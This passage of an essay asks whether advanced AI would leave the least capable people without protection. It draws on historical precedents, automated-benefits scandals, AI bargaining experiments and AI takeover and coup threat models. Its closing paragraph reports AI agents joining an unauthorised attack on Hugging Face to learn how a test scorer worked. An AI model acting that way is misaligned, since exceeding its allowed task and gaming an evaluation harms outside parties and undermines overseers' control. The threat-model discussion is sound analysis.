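Being useful worked against enslaved people, because planters profited from their labour and fought to keep it. But the enslaved had some force of their own. Bennett and Dawkins credit both rebels in Demerara and campaigners in Britain with reviving the fight against slavery in 1823. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planter-led militias killed hundreds of people and burned churches, which disgusted much of the British public.

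British sympathy also had a limit. For eleven years, Britons paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because duties protected their colonies from slave-grown imports. In 1846, under popular pressure, Parliament equalised the duties. Sugar production and demand for slaves then rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba.

Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade because it was the most expensive of its kind, and they call it the only clear case of a state bearing such costs on moral grounds. The campaign is good evidence that a powerful country can act against its own interests for people who can't vote in it. It also suggests that such action is rare and requires an organised group whose votes the government needs.

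### Public pensions

Retired people do little paid work, and few could resist the police, but almost every country has public pensions. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999) count 166 countries that have them in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)*.

In *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, the same two economists ask why the old do so well in politics. One answer is that lobbying takes time, and retired people give up no wages to do it. A worker who earns $30 an hour gives up $300 by spending ten working hours on a campaign. The other answer is that nearly everyone expects to grow old and so has a stake in pensions, whereas few people expect to change their race, sex or even occupation. In another paper, *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, they add that workers divide their political effort between their age group and their occupation,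 while the retired can put all of theirs into their age group.

*Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) found that democracies spent about the same share of national income on pensions as dictatorships with similar economies and populations, or slightly less. This suggests that voting isn't the main reason for pensions, and they clearly don't require democracy. Votes may still protect pensioners where there are elections, because a dictator may pay pensions to prevent unrest while an elected government pays them to stay in office.

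Pensions may also be useful to employers. One of the theories in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (II)* (1999) is that retirement raises productivity. On that theory, pensions exist partly to pay older workers to leave their jobs. They would lose that purpose if machines did the work.

Pensions are less helpful to people who could never earn much, because benefits commonly rise with lifetime earnings. Many systems also pay today's pensioners out of today's wages. If three workers earn 100 units each and pay a fifth of that, they can give one pensioner 60. If AI cut their wages to 10 each, the same rate would raise only 6, and the government would have to get the rest from the owners of the machines. Pensions would then be funded mostly by people who won't need a state pension in old age, rather than by workers who expect to need one.

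If AI took most people's jobs, they would have as much time for politics as pensioners have now, and might become just as good at getting money from the government. The extra time would help only if politicians still responded to large numbers of people making an effort. Owners could use AI to write letters, run campaigns and lobby officials around the clock, so free time might no longer be much of an advantage.

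### Disabled people and the Nazi killings

Some people with severe disabilities can't work, vote or ask for help. Rich countries still pay them benefits and fund much of their care. Their relatives vote and lobby for this support, and anyone might need it after an accident. Many disabled people also organise for themselves. In 1977 American activists occupied a federal office in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed long-delayed rules against discrimination in programmes it funded.

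Germans in 1939 also had disabled relatives and could expect accidents and old age, but they no longer had free elections, a free press or independent courts. That year the Nazi government began killing disabled children, and it soon extended the killing to adults in institutions. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*, officials sent institutions a form that stressed each patient's capacity to work. Teams of three doctors then used the forms to decide who would die. By the programme's own count, its staff gassed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941. Historians estimate that about 250,000 people died in all phases of the programme.

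Ability to work mattered most in the Nazis' selection of which adult patients to kill, according to *Exclusion of adults*, a page on a memorial website. Patients who were bedridden or disruptive were also less likely to survive. Heredity played no significant part, although the Nazis justified the killings partly by claiming that disabled people threatened the nation's heredity. Holocaust Centre North's *The ability to work* reports similar evidence from one asylum, Uchtspringe, where patients able to learn and work had a much higher chance of survival. Usefulness thus protected some patients, but it would offer little protection in a future where hardly anybody is useful.

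Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, attacked the killings in a sermon on 3 August 1941. He told his listeners that if the state could kill unproductive people, "woe betide us all when we become old and frail". In the longer text on The History Place's *World War II in Europe*, he also warned of the danger to people worn out by work and to soldiers who came home disabled.

A Nazi official wanted to hang Galen. A memo in German History in Documents and Images' *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* records that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared the regime would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, during the war. Hitler did not punish Galen, and three weeks after the sermon he ordered a halt to the gassing programme. People's fear of being next seems to have worked here, and it mattered to the regime because it needed Westphalians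 to fight and work.

The protests may not have been the only reason for the halt. Some historians point out that the programme had by then killed about as many people as its planners intended. Earlier protests had failed. According to *Response to ‘Non-complicit: Revisiting Hans Asperger’s Career in Nazi-era Vienna’*, people in Vienna protested publicly in September 1940, almost a year before the halt. The killing of children continued after the halt, and in August 1942 medical staff resumed killing adults, using drugs and starvation instead of gas.

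Patients further east had even less protection. By the autumn of 1941, SS and police units had murdered some 30,000 of them in Pomerania, West Prussia and occupied Poland to make room for ethnic German settlers. According to the museum, the SS killed patients in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union mainly for economic and material reasons, and the army and the SS used the emptied hospitals as barracks and stores. These patients were no more helpless than those in Westphalia, but the regime cared far less about the goodwill of the people around them. Sympathy for patients in Germany also did not always extend to people abroad. Six weeks after his sermon, Galen wrote a letter endorsing Hitler's war in the east.

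### Oil money for citizens

An oil field employs few people and produces far more than they earn, so places with a lot of oil are the closest thing today to a country that lives on the output of machines. Their governments have shared the oil money in quite different ways.

Norway saves its oil income in a state fund and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent of the fund a year. The money goes into the ordinary government budget and helps pay for hospitals, pensions and disability benefits. People who need more tend to get more, though Norwegians don't receive a cheque from the fund itself. Most of the welfare system also covers foreigners who live and work in Norway legally.

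Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in a fund since 1976 and pays residents a yearly dividend regardless of need. In October 2026 it began paying nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). That is $100 a month per person, which helps a poor family but isn't enough to live on.

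Voters like the dividend, but they also want other things from the state. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) reports that the governor had proposed about $3,600 per person for 2026. Paying that much would have used up about half the state's savings, and some legislators preferred to spend the money on schools. The 2025 dividend, also $1,000, was the smallest ever after inflation. Proposed public funds for AI wealth could face the same yearly argument. El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) adds that some people with felony convictions, a group few politicians want to defend, can't claim the dividend.

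In the Gulf states, government support depends mainly on citizenship. Kuwait has about 4.5 million residents, and about 1.5 million of them are citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Citizens have access to government jobs, housing support and other benefits. Migrants do much of the work that keeps the country running, but most receive only their wages, and the government can send them home and admit others.

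This is strong evidence that states don't look after people according to how useful their work is. Kuwait's rulers do have other uses for citizens, such as staffing the army and police and providing political support. A population can therefore live well on wealth that other people or machines produce, as long as its rulers have some reason to share it.

Kuwait's government has been reducing the number of people it must share resources with. *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* (Basir, 2026) reports that it revoked the citizenship of more than 71,000 people between March 2024 and April 2026. That is nearly one for every twenty current citizens, not counting wives and descendants who lost their nationality as a result. Many of those affected were women who had become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis. The government cites fraud, dual nationality and security, while Human Rights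 Watch says at least three cases looked politically motivated. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that a further round in October 2026 included a billionaire. Other citizens had good reason to fear being next, but that did not stop the campaign.

### If AI did the work and the enforcing

Optimists can cite these cases as good evidence that weakness doesn't always lead to destitution. Critics reply that the protectors were human and relied on institutions that needed other humans. Sailors manned Britain's patrols, priests read out Galen's sermon, and clerks and taxpayers keep pensions going. This objection would matter most if AI did nearly all the work and machines also did the policing and fighting.

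Usefulness would then protect almost nobody. Helpless people would also lose the indirect protection they get from useful relatives and neighbours. Goebbels, for example, worried about keeping the support of Westphalia's population rather than about the patients.

Votes would still protect people if the machines obeyed elected governments, and machines might even obey more reliably than officials do. A payment system that no minister could switch off would keep sending disability benefits, whatever the minister thought of the recipients. But someone would have to be able to change the system, at least to correct mistakes, and that person could also stop the payments. The Dissenters had power over British governments because a party that lost an election had to leave office, whereas rulers with machines that obeyed only them could stay in office after losing.

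Owners of AI would still have some reason to protect the helpless, because they could have strokes or develop dementia themselves. They would want laws to stop other people from emptying their accounts, and those laws would protect any helpless person who had property. The laws would not protect someone who lived on benefits, which the owners would never expect to need.

Sympathy is the most likely to survive, since it doesn't require the weak to have anything to offer. Acting on it might also become much cheaper. In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, supporting the ninety poor people took 9 percent of the owners' income. If that income grew tenfold while the cost of support stayed the same, support would take 0.9 percent, half the share of income that Britain gave up each year to end slavery. But Britain mostly gave up profits and paid no compensation to the people it freed,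 so its example is a weaker precedent for paying people's living costs indefinitely.

Fewer people's sympathy would matter, too. Suppose a secret killing programme needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one exposes it is over 99 percent. If machines did most of the work and the programme needed only five people, the chance would be 23 percent. Human staff are far from a reliable safeguard, since doctors and nurses carried out the Nazi killings. But Galen had to know about the killings to protest against them, and he said in his sermon that officials in Berlin made no secret of them. A machine might also report the programme or refuse to take part, but only if its makers had wanted it to and nobody had since changed it.

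## Effects of present AI systems on people with little money or skill

Governments already use automated systems to demand money from poor people, and anyone with a phone can get advice from AI. These uses give some early evidence on whether machines make weak people weaker, though only in a world that still has courts, elections and human police. In the cases about benefits and taxes, the least capable are people near the bottom of today's population. In the experiments, they are workers and business owners who do worse than their peers, or people whose AI is weaker than the other side's.

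### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Recipients of income support in Australia report what they earned each fortnight. In 2015 the government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. If that average was higher than what she had reported, the department asked her to prove that she had not hidden any income. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

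Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The program therefore counts $1,000 of unreported income for each of her thirteen fortnights on benefits, or $13,000 in total. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns (the real rules were more complicated), she now has a debt of $6,500 despite having reported everything correctly. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so it did the most harm to people with irregular work.

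The department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people had to disprove debts with years-old payslips and bank statements. By the end of 2019, the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, or about $2,000 each.

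Robodebt calculated debts by division and subtraction, without AI. The damage came from officials who wanted savings and from a process that let the government send wrong demands at almost no cost, even though disproving one could take days. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. A royal commission later found that the proposal put to cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared four other people, and it referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

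The institutions that should have protected recipients failed to do so for years. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law, and it continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it did not. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut all debts based on averages to zero, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. The victims eventually got their money back, but it took lawyers, journalists and government officials willing to admit the error.

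### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare allowances in advance, so parents had to estimate their income without knowing exactly what counted. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that from 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the cost. It also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion.

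The penalties were far too large for the mistakes. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that a parent could lose the entire allowance over a typing error in a child's date of birth. A family that was entitled to €10,000 but received €10,200 should have had to repay €200. Under this all-or-nothing approach, it could have to repay the full €10,200, which it had already spent on childcare. By one estimate, the authority wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters.

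From 2013 the authority used a computer model that gave applications a risk score, which helped it to choose whom to check. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it adjusted itself using past cases, and says that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications got no explanation of the score. The tax office also admitted singling out some 11,000 families as dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). But officials and judges, not the model, applied the rule that a family could lose everything over a small mistake, and a fairer way of choosing suspects would not have made that rule less harsh.

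The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month after offering victims generous compensation. NL Times (2026) reports that 44,000 people received it, but that a newspaper's sources say at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The government had counted many parents as victims because it believed the authority had stopped their allowances without warning. An official audit has since confirmed that records of earlier letters exist. If the sources are right, the state first took far too much from parents and then, once voters were angry, compensated too many of them. This suggests that public anger still considerably influences a democratic government.

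### Which taxpayers the American system chose to audit

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues found that the US Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The agency does not record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers.

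Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. Choosing those with the most unpaid tax would not have led the agency to audit Black claimants more often than others. The gap in audit rates tended to grow when a model was designed to reduce the number of audits that found nothing, or to detect only wrongly claimed credits.

Whether a tax agency's program aims to avoid wasted audits or to recover the most money can matter more than how capable the program is. One return might have a 90 percent chance of a $1,000 error, and another a 30 percent chance of a $20,000 error. An agency that wants few wasted audits will pick the first, although the second would bring in $6,000 on average and the first only $900. A more capable AI with the same goal might find more people whose errors are likely but small. Small claims are also easier to check by post, while a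 rich person's affairs may need a trained auditor.

The American system relied mainly on rules and statistical scores, and only the Dutch system included a program that learned from past cases. None of these systems used AI that can read documents and hold a conversation. They are therefore good evidence of how governments use cheap automated coercion, but weak evidence of how modern AI would handle the same work.

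Later reforms have not solved the problem. In August 2025 Australia's Ombudsman reported that an automated system for penalising job seekers had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the system went on cancelling payments without that step. Some of these cancellations happened while the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was holding hearings. Its final report (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that the government let independent experts inspect the algorithms, and that a public body have the power to audit such systems.

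### Surveillance, weapons and the need for willing police

To physically coerce people, a government has to identify its opponents, keep track of them, decide what to do and then arrest or attack them. AI has made the most progress on identifying and tracking opponents.

Mass surveillance used to take a lot of labour. Lionel Page writes in *AI and democracy* (2026) that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants near the end, or one for every 57 people in a country of about 16 million. Page worries that a government could instead assign each citizen an AI agent to read their messages and perhaps listen to their conversations. At 10 cents per person per day, a price chosen only for illustration, watching 16 million people would cost $584 million a year. The government would also no longer have to worry that an informant might sympathise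 with a neighbour.

Surveillance can also reduce how often police or soldiers have to confront a crowd. If software identifies fifty organisers early, a few officers can arrest them at home, which may prevent a demonstration of 50,000 people where soldiers could have refused to shoot.

The best evidence on whether governments use AI to suppress unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of government purchases with reports of protests and other unrest. They found that local police bought more facial recognition software after unrest in their area. To test whether the software worked, they looked at fine days, when more people protest. Fine weather increased unrest less where police had bought more of the software. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software, including products for ordinary customers.

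Weather is a good test because police can't control it. But the data on unrest come from news reports, so censorship could make an area look calmer than it was. Police who buy facial recognition may also be improving their work in other ways. Humans still made the arrests, so the study shows AI making police more effective rather than replacing them.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in imports of American AI.

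Better surveillance may reduce what poor people receive from their government. A government that can't tell who might rebel has reason to keep everyone fairly content. If it can identify its opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu tested this idea on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. Counties with surveillance systems spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. The systems were mostly police databases rather than modern AI, and counties that adopted them early may have differed in other ways. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that people who can no longer threaten a government get less from it.

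AI has made less progress in replacing soldiers. In Russia's war against Ukraine, both armies rely heavily on drones. A person usually steers each one, though if jamming cuts the radio link, some drones can keep following a target the pilot has already chosen. Pilots can be kilometres from the fighting, so an army needs fewer people who will risk their lives. But an army that needs a pilot for every drone needs many pilots, and they can still refuse to attack. If one pilot could control 50 drones, a force of 1,000 would need only 20 pilots, whom a ruler could choose for their loyalty. There is no well-documented case of a government putting down protests at home with weapons that choose their own targets.

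### Whether AI helps the less skilled catch up

AI might make people with little skill more capable, which could give them more leverage. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. It raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, with the largest gains among new and less skilled workers. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months of experience who didn't. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

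Part of the explanation is that the assistant had learned from conversations that went well, so it passed on the best workers' habits to beginners. This narrowed the gap in skill but may not have given beginners more bargaining power, because an employer who can train a new worker in two months instead of six has less reason to fear that current workers will leave. The study measured how much people produced but not whether they could demand more pay for it. Even large gains today are weak evidence about wages once machines can do the whole job.

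In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI mentor that they could message on WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no clear difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15 percent better with the mentor, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

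Both groups asked the mentor for advice. Based on an exploratory analysis, Otis and colleagues suggest that the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. An owner whose shop is failing may ask how to save it and be told to run an expensive advertising campaign. A more successful owner may ask how to write a notice or which product to add, and advice on these questions is less likely to be disastrous.

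The call-centre assistant was useful partly because the company had chosen a narrow task for it and the customers supplied the questions. The Kenyan owners had to work out what to ask and which suggestions to follow. People with little schooling or money are often in the owners' position, with many problems at once and no savings to cover a mistake. But the mentor used a 2023 AI model, and a newer one might give safer advice or ask better questions before advising.

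### Bargaining with a weaker agent

AI advice about a contract can be useful whatever AI the other side has. But in haggling, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the outcome depends more on which side has the better AI than on how good both AIs are.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine AI models bargain with each other over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price. The seller's agent had access to the wholesale cost and tried to keep the price high. The agents exchanged offers for up to thirty rounds.

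Zhu and colleagues tested what a weak agent costs its user by having two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with each other and then replacing one copy with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | Seller's loss if the seller uses it | Buyer's extra cost if the buyer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 6.9% | 1.1% |

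A small shopkeeper with a weak agent would therefore lose more than a customer with a weak agent. But the average payment in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the percentages must mostly reflect house sales, and the effect on everyday purchases could be different.

Weaker agents also overspent more often. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its user's budget in 11.8 percent of cases, while the strongest models did so in 3 percent or fewer. A person with savings could absorb the extra expense, but someone living from one payday to the next might miss the rent. However, agents with smaller budgets won price cuts nearly 9 percentage points larger than agents with the largest budgets did, partly because agents with plenty of money tended to accept the first price they could afford. Some also revealed how much they could spend, and the seller then raised the price.

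All this happened in a simulation, where another AI model estimated the wholesale costs and judged whether the two sides had reached a deal. The models are also old by 2026 standards. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a useful comparison because people exchanged real belongings. Sixty-nine of the company's employees told its Claude AI what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. The AI agents then bargained for them without asking for approval.

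Anthropic ran the market four times, but people exchanged goods based on only one version. In two versions everyone's agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Opus users made about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences are substantial. In one version Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

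The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, and rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as Opus users did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got from Opus and 11 preferred what they got from Haiku. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a result at least this favourable to Opus would come up about 17 percent of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not reliably help, so users could not easily make up for a weaker model.

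The experiment was small, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that strength matters because it sells the stronger model. Both experiments nevertheless found that weaker agents got worse deals, even though the participants in Project Deal were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another. If a family's agent negotiated $5,000 of purchases a year, a 2 percent disadvantage would cost the family $100 and a 12 percent disadvantage would cost it $600. A shop that charged everyone the same fixed price would remove this disadvantage.

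### Persuasion without force

A company or government that can persuade people to give up money or support may not need to threaten them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

A charity could use AI's ability to persuade to raise more money for disabled people, but a lender could use it to sell bad loans, and a government could use it to convince voters that cuts to benefits are fair. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that extra training and particular instructions could make a model much more persuasive, but also tended to make the information it gave less accurate.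 Whoever trains and instructs the models therefore has more influence than the people who talk to them. This matters for the weakest people, because votes and public sympathy are among their few protections.

### Whether cheap advice can help people fight back

Page (2026) is more hopeful about everyday life than about surveillance. *Power to the laypeople!* argues that experts have "intellectual market power" because most people can't check their claims. During the pandemic, for example, the French scientist Didier Raoult used his status to promote hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, although his studies were poor. Today anyone can ask an AI about the drug and get a clear answer in ordinary language.

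*Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* (Page, 2026) applies the same reasoning to firms. Companies hide fees and make prices hard to compare and subscriptions hard to cancel. In a study of 48,154 visitors to software companies' websites, at most 0.2 percent of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second. An AI can read the whole agreement and point out the expensive parts. This would help the least educated most, because lawyers and accountants can already do this themselves.

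People could also use AI to check on politicians. Page describes Rosie, a program Brazilian activists launched in 2016 that flags politicians' suspicious expense claims and publishes them. He also cites an experiment with around 3,000 people in which asking AI about political questions improved their knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did. AI may therefore have added little for people who already knew how to search.

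The economist David Autor (2024) gives a historical reason for caution. In 2005, the internet entrepreneur Marc Andreessen was excited that a 14-year-old in Romania or Vietnam had all the information needed to apply knowledge freely. Computers did make information easy to get, but this made the ability to act on it more valuable, and power and income went to highly educated people who make decisions. Autor still thinks modern AI could help people without elite training, partly because it can suggest a decision as well as provide facts, unlike a search engine. The Kenyan experiment shows that such suggestions can also harm people who find it difficult to judge them.

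Page's hope depends on AI acting in its user's interest. He writes that competition, transparency and market forces would have to stop AI companies from steering answers towards particular interests. People who can't pay may be the least protected, since a company that earns nothing from them directly could accept money to recommend a lender or a landlord. AI advice would also be less useful if firms used stronger AI to write more confusing contracts, just as a weak bargaining agent is less useful against a better one.

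Officials can ignore even a person who has perfect advice. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that hears appeals about benefits, ruled that averaging income did not prove that someone owed a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averages for other people. Few of them knew about the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first level of review. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish important decisions from that level.

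Cheap AI might have made a bigger difference if it had helped everyone appeal. If only one person in twenty challenges a false debt, an agency can cancel that debt and still collect from the other nineteen, but if all twenty appeal, handling the appeals may cost more than the debts bring in. The agency could respond by using another machine to reject the appeals, and recipients would then need a court where people still read them.

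## Whether this is the central risk

Australians who received false debts could still vote, get legal help and go to court. The writers who worry most about AI expect people to lose far more than money, and most of them don't single out the poor.

Whether harm to the least capable people is the central risk depends on whether it is more likely or more serious than the other harms AI might do, and whether preventing it would also prevent most of those harms. It also depends on whether the harm would fall mainly on the least capable people, as claimed, or on nearly everyone.

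The most likely harm from AI may not be the most serious. If AI had a 30 percent chance of leaving a billion people destitute and a separate 5 percent chance of killing all eight billion, destitution would be six times as likely. But the expected number of victims would be 300 million for destitution and 400 million for extinction, and death is worse than poverty. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the ranking by expected victims.

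### Accounts in which everyone loses

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies can't reliably choose the goals of their AI systems, because they grow the systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. A superintelligence with strange goals would seek energy and materials to pursue them. Even without hating anyone, it could use up what people need to survive, and they couldn't stop it.

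If they are right, this harm is as grave as any could be, but money and talent would not protect anyone from it. Billionaires, generals and the engineers who built the system would lose what they need to live, along with the weakest people. "The least capable" here can only mean all humans compared with AI. One of the few reasons to expect that owning property would help is Assadi's hope that AI systems would respect human property to protect their own.

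*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower way for everyone to lose out, without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI abilities. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. Nobody has ever seen a state or an economy run without them, so it is easy to overlook how much this need protects people.

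Competition would then push people out. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps slow human officials falls behind its rivals. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Even if every AI system did what its user asked, the economy as a whole could serve people less and less.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms might stop supplying goods to customers who have so little to spend. Some things, such as entertainment, might still be cheap and plentiful while people struggle to pay for food.

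Capable people could lose influence too. Markets could move too fast for investors to follow, and politicians could pass AI-drafted laws that few humans understand. But poor people would probably run short of necessities first. Suppose a poor household earns 100 units and spends 60 on necessities, while a rich one earns 1,000 and spends 100. If the price of necessities doubles, the poor household needs 120 units, which it can't afford, while the rich one needs 200 and has 800 left. Prices would have to rise more than tenfold before the rich household couldn't afford necessities either. On this account, the least capable would lose access to resources first, and nearly everyone else could follow.

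### Accounts in which a few people win

"The Intelligence Curse" (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, comes closest to the claim. It extends the theory of rentier states to AI. Governments build schools and companies pay good salaries because capable people bring in taxes and profits, or because unhappy people could threaten those in charge. Once AI brings in the money, spending on people stops paying for itself. Parents may still prefer a human teacher, for example, but that won't keep teachers employed if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

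Drago expects that, without deliberate action to prevent it, a few owners will become extremely rich while most people struggle to meet basic needs or depend on charity. This would affect many people who are doing well today. A company might first stop hiring junior analysts, then dismiss most of its staff, and finally find that AI makes better decisions than its chief executive. Unlike in the accounts where everyone loses, some people would still gain, at least for a while, and the "permanent underclass" debate was mostly about how to be one of them.

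The record of oil states only partly supports this forecast, since some of them share their income generously. The comparison is also imperfect, because the owner of an oil field can live off it for years, while an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors. AI companies may therefore never have the easy income of an oil state. But that would hardly help people without work, because a company that is still competing has no more reason to support them than one that has already won.

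In the intelligence curse, the powerful neglect people they no longer need. The powerful might also use AI to seize power. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a handful of people might come to make all the important decisions about the future. Large undertakings have always required many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could carry out projects of this size without their help.

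Such a group might stage a coup with military AI that is loyal to one official instead of the law, secretly serves the company that trained it, or has been taken over by hackers. Tom Davidson and his co-authors make a similar case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson has also pointed out that this danger closely resembles a takeover by misaligned AI. In both, very capable systems seize power, and the difference is whether they do it for themselves or for the people who control them.

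Most of today's powerful people would lose as well. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, an American president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A council that one of the companies quietly influences produces economic models that predict disaster, and the proposal fails. The president has far more money, allies and information than a woman living on disability benefits, but neither can change the outcome.

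Even so, 80,000 Hours concedes that AI might create so much wealth that people without any say could live better than the very rich do now, if their rulers allowed it. Rulers who were certain of keeping power would also have less reason to silence or torture opponents. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments very convincing, but they show that losing influence and losing resources are separate harms, which the claim tends to treat as one. A seizure of power would almost certainly take away most people's influence, but it might or might not leave them without the resources they need.

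### Whether coups matter more than lost wages

Some critics think the intelligence curse argument puts too much weight on a slow and fairly weak cause. If people lose control for any reason other than misaligned AI, they expect it to happen through coups, propaganda or lobbying, which could all happen before human work loses its value. A general with loyal drones could take over a country where most people still have jobs, and retraining workers would not stop him.

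Defenders of the economic argument reply that such pressure can act quickly. It can build up unnoticed and then cause major change in a crisis, as when the world wars rapidly reshaped industrial states. Leaders can also anticipate events and act early. They add that coups and lobbying become easier once governments and companies need fewer people. Critics answer that rapid change and crises would help plotters just as much.

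The critics seem right about how people would probably lose political power, and the defenders seem right about why that loss could leave them hungry. If a ruler seizes power while he still needs workers, then by Olson's argument he has a reason to leave them enough to keep working. If work loses its value while elections still count, voters can demand a share of what the machines produce. The weakest people are in the greatest danger if a ruler seizes power and work also loses its value, because he would neither need them nor have to answer to them.

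### Harm that nobody ordered

Coups, lobbying and job cuts are all the work of people who expect to gain, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can also harm outsiders when no human has told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

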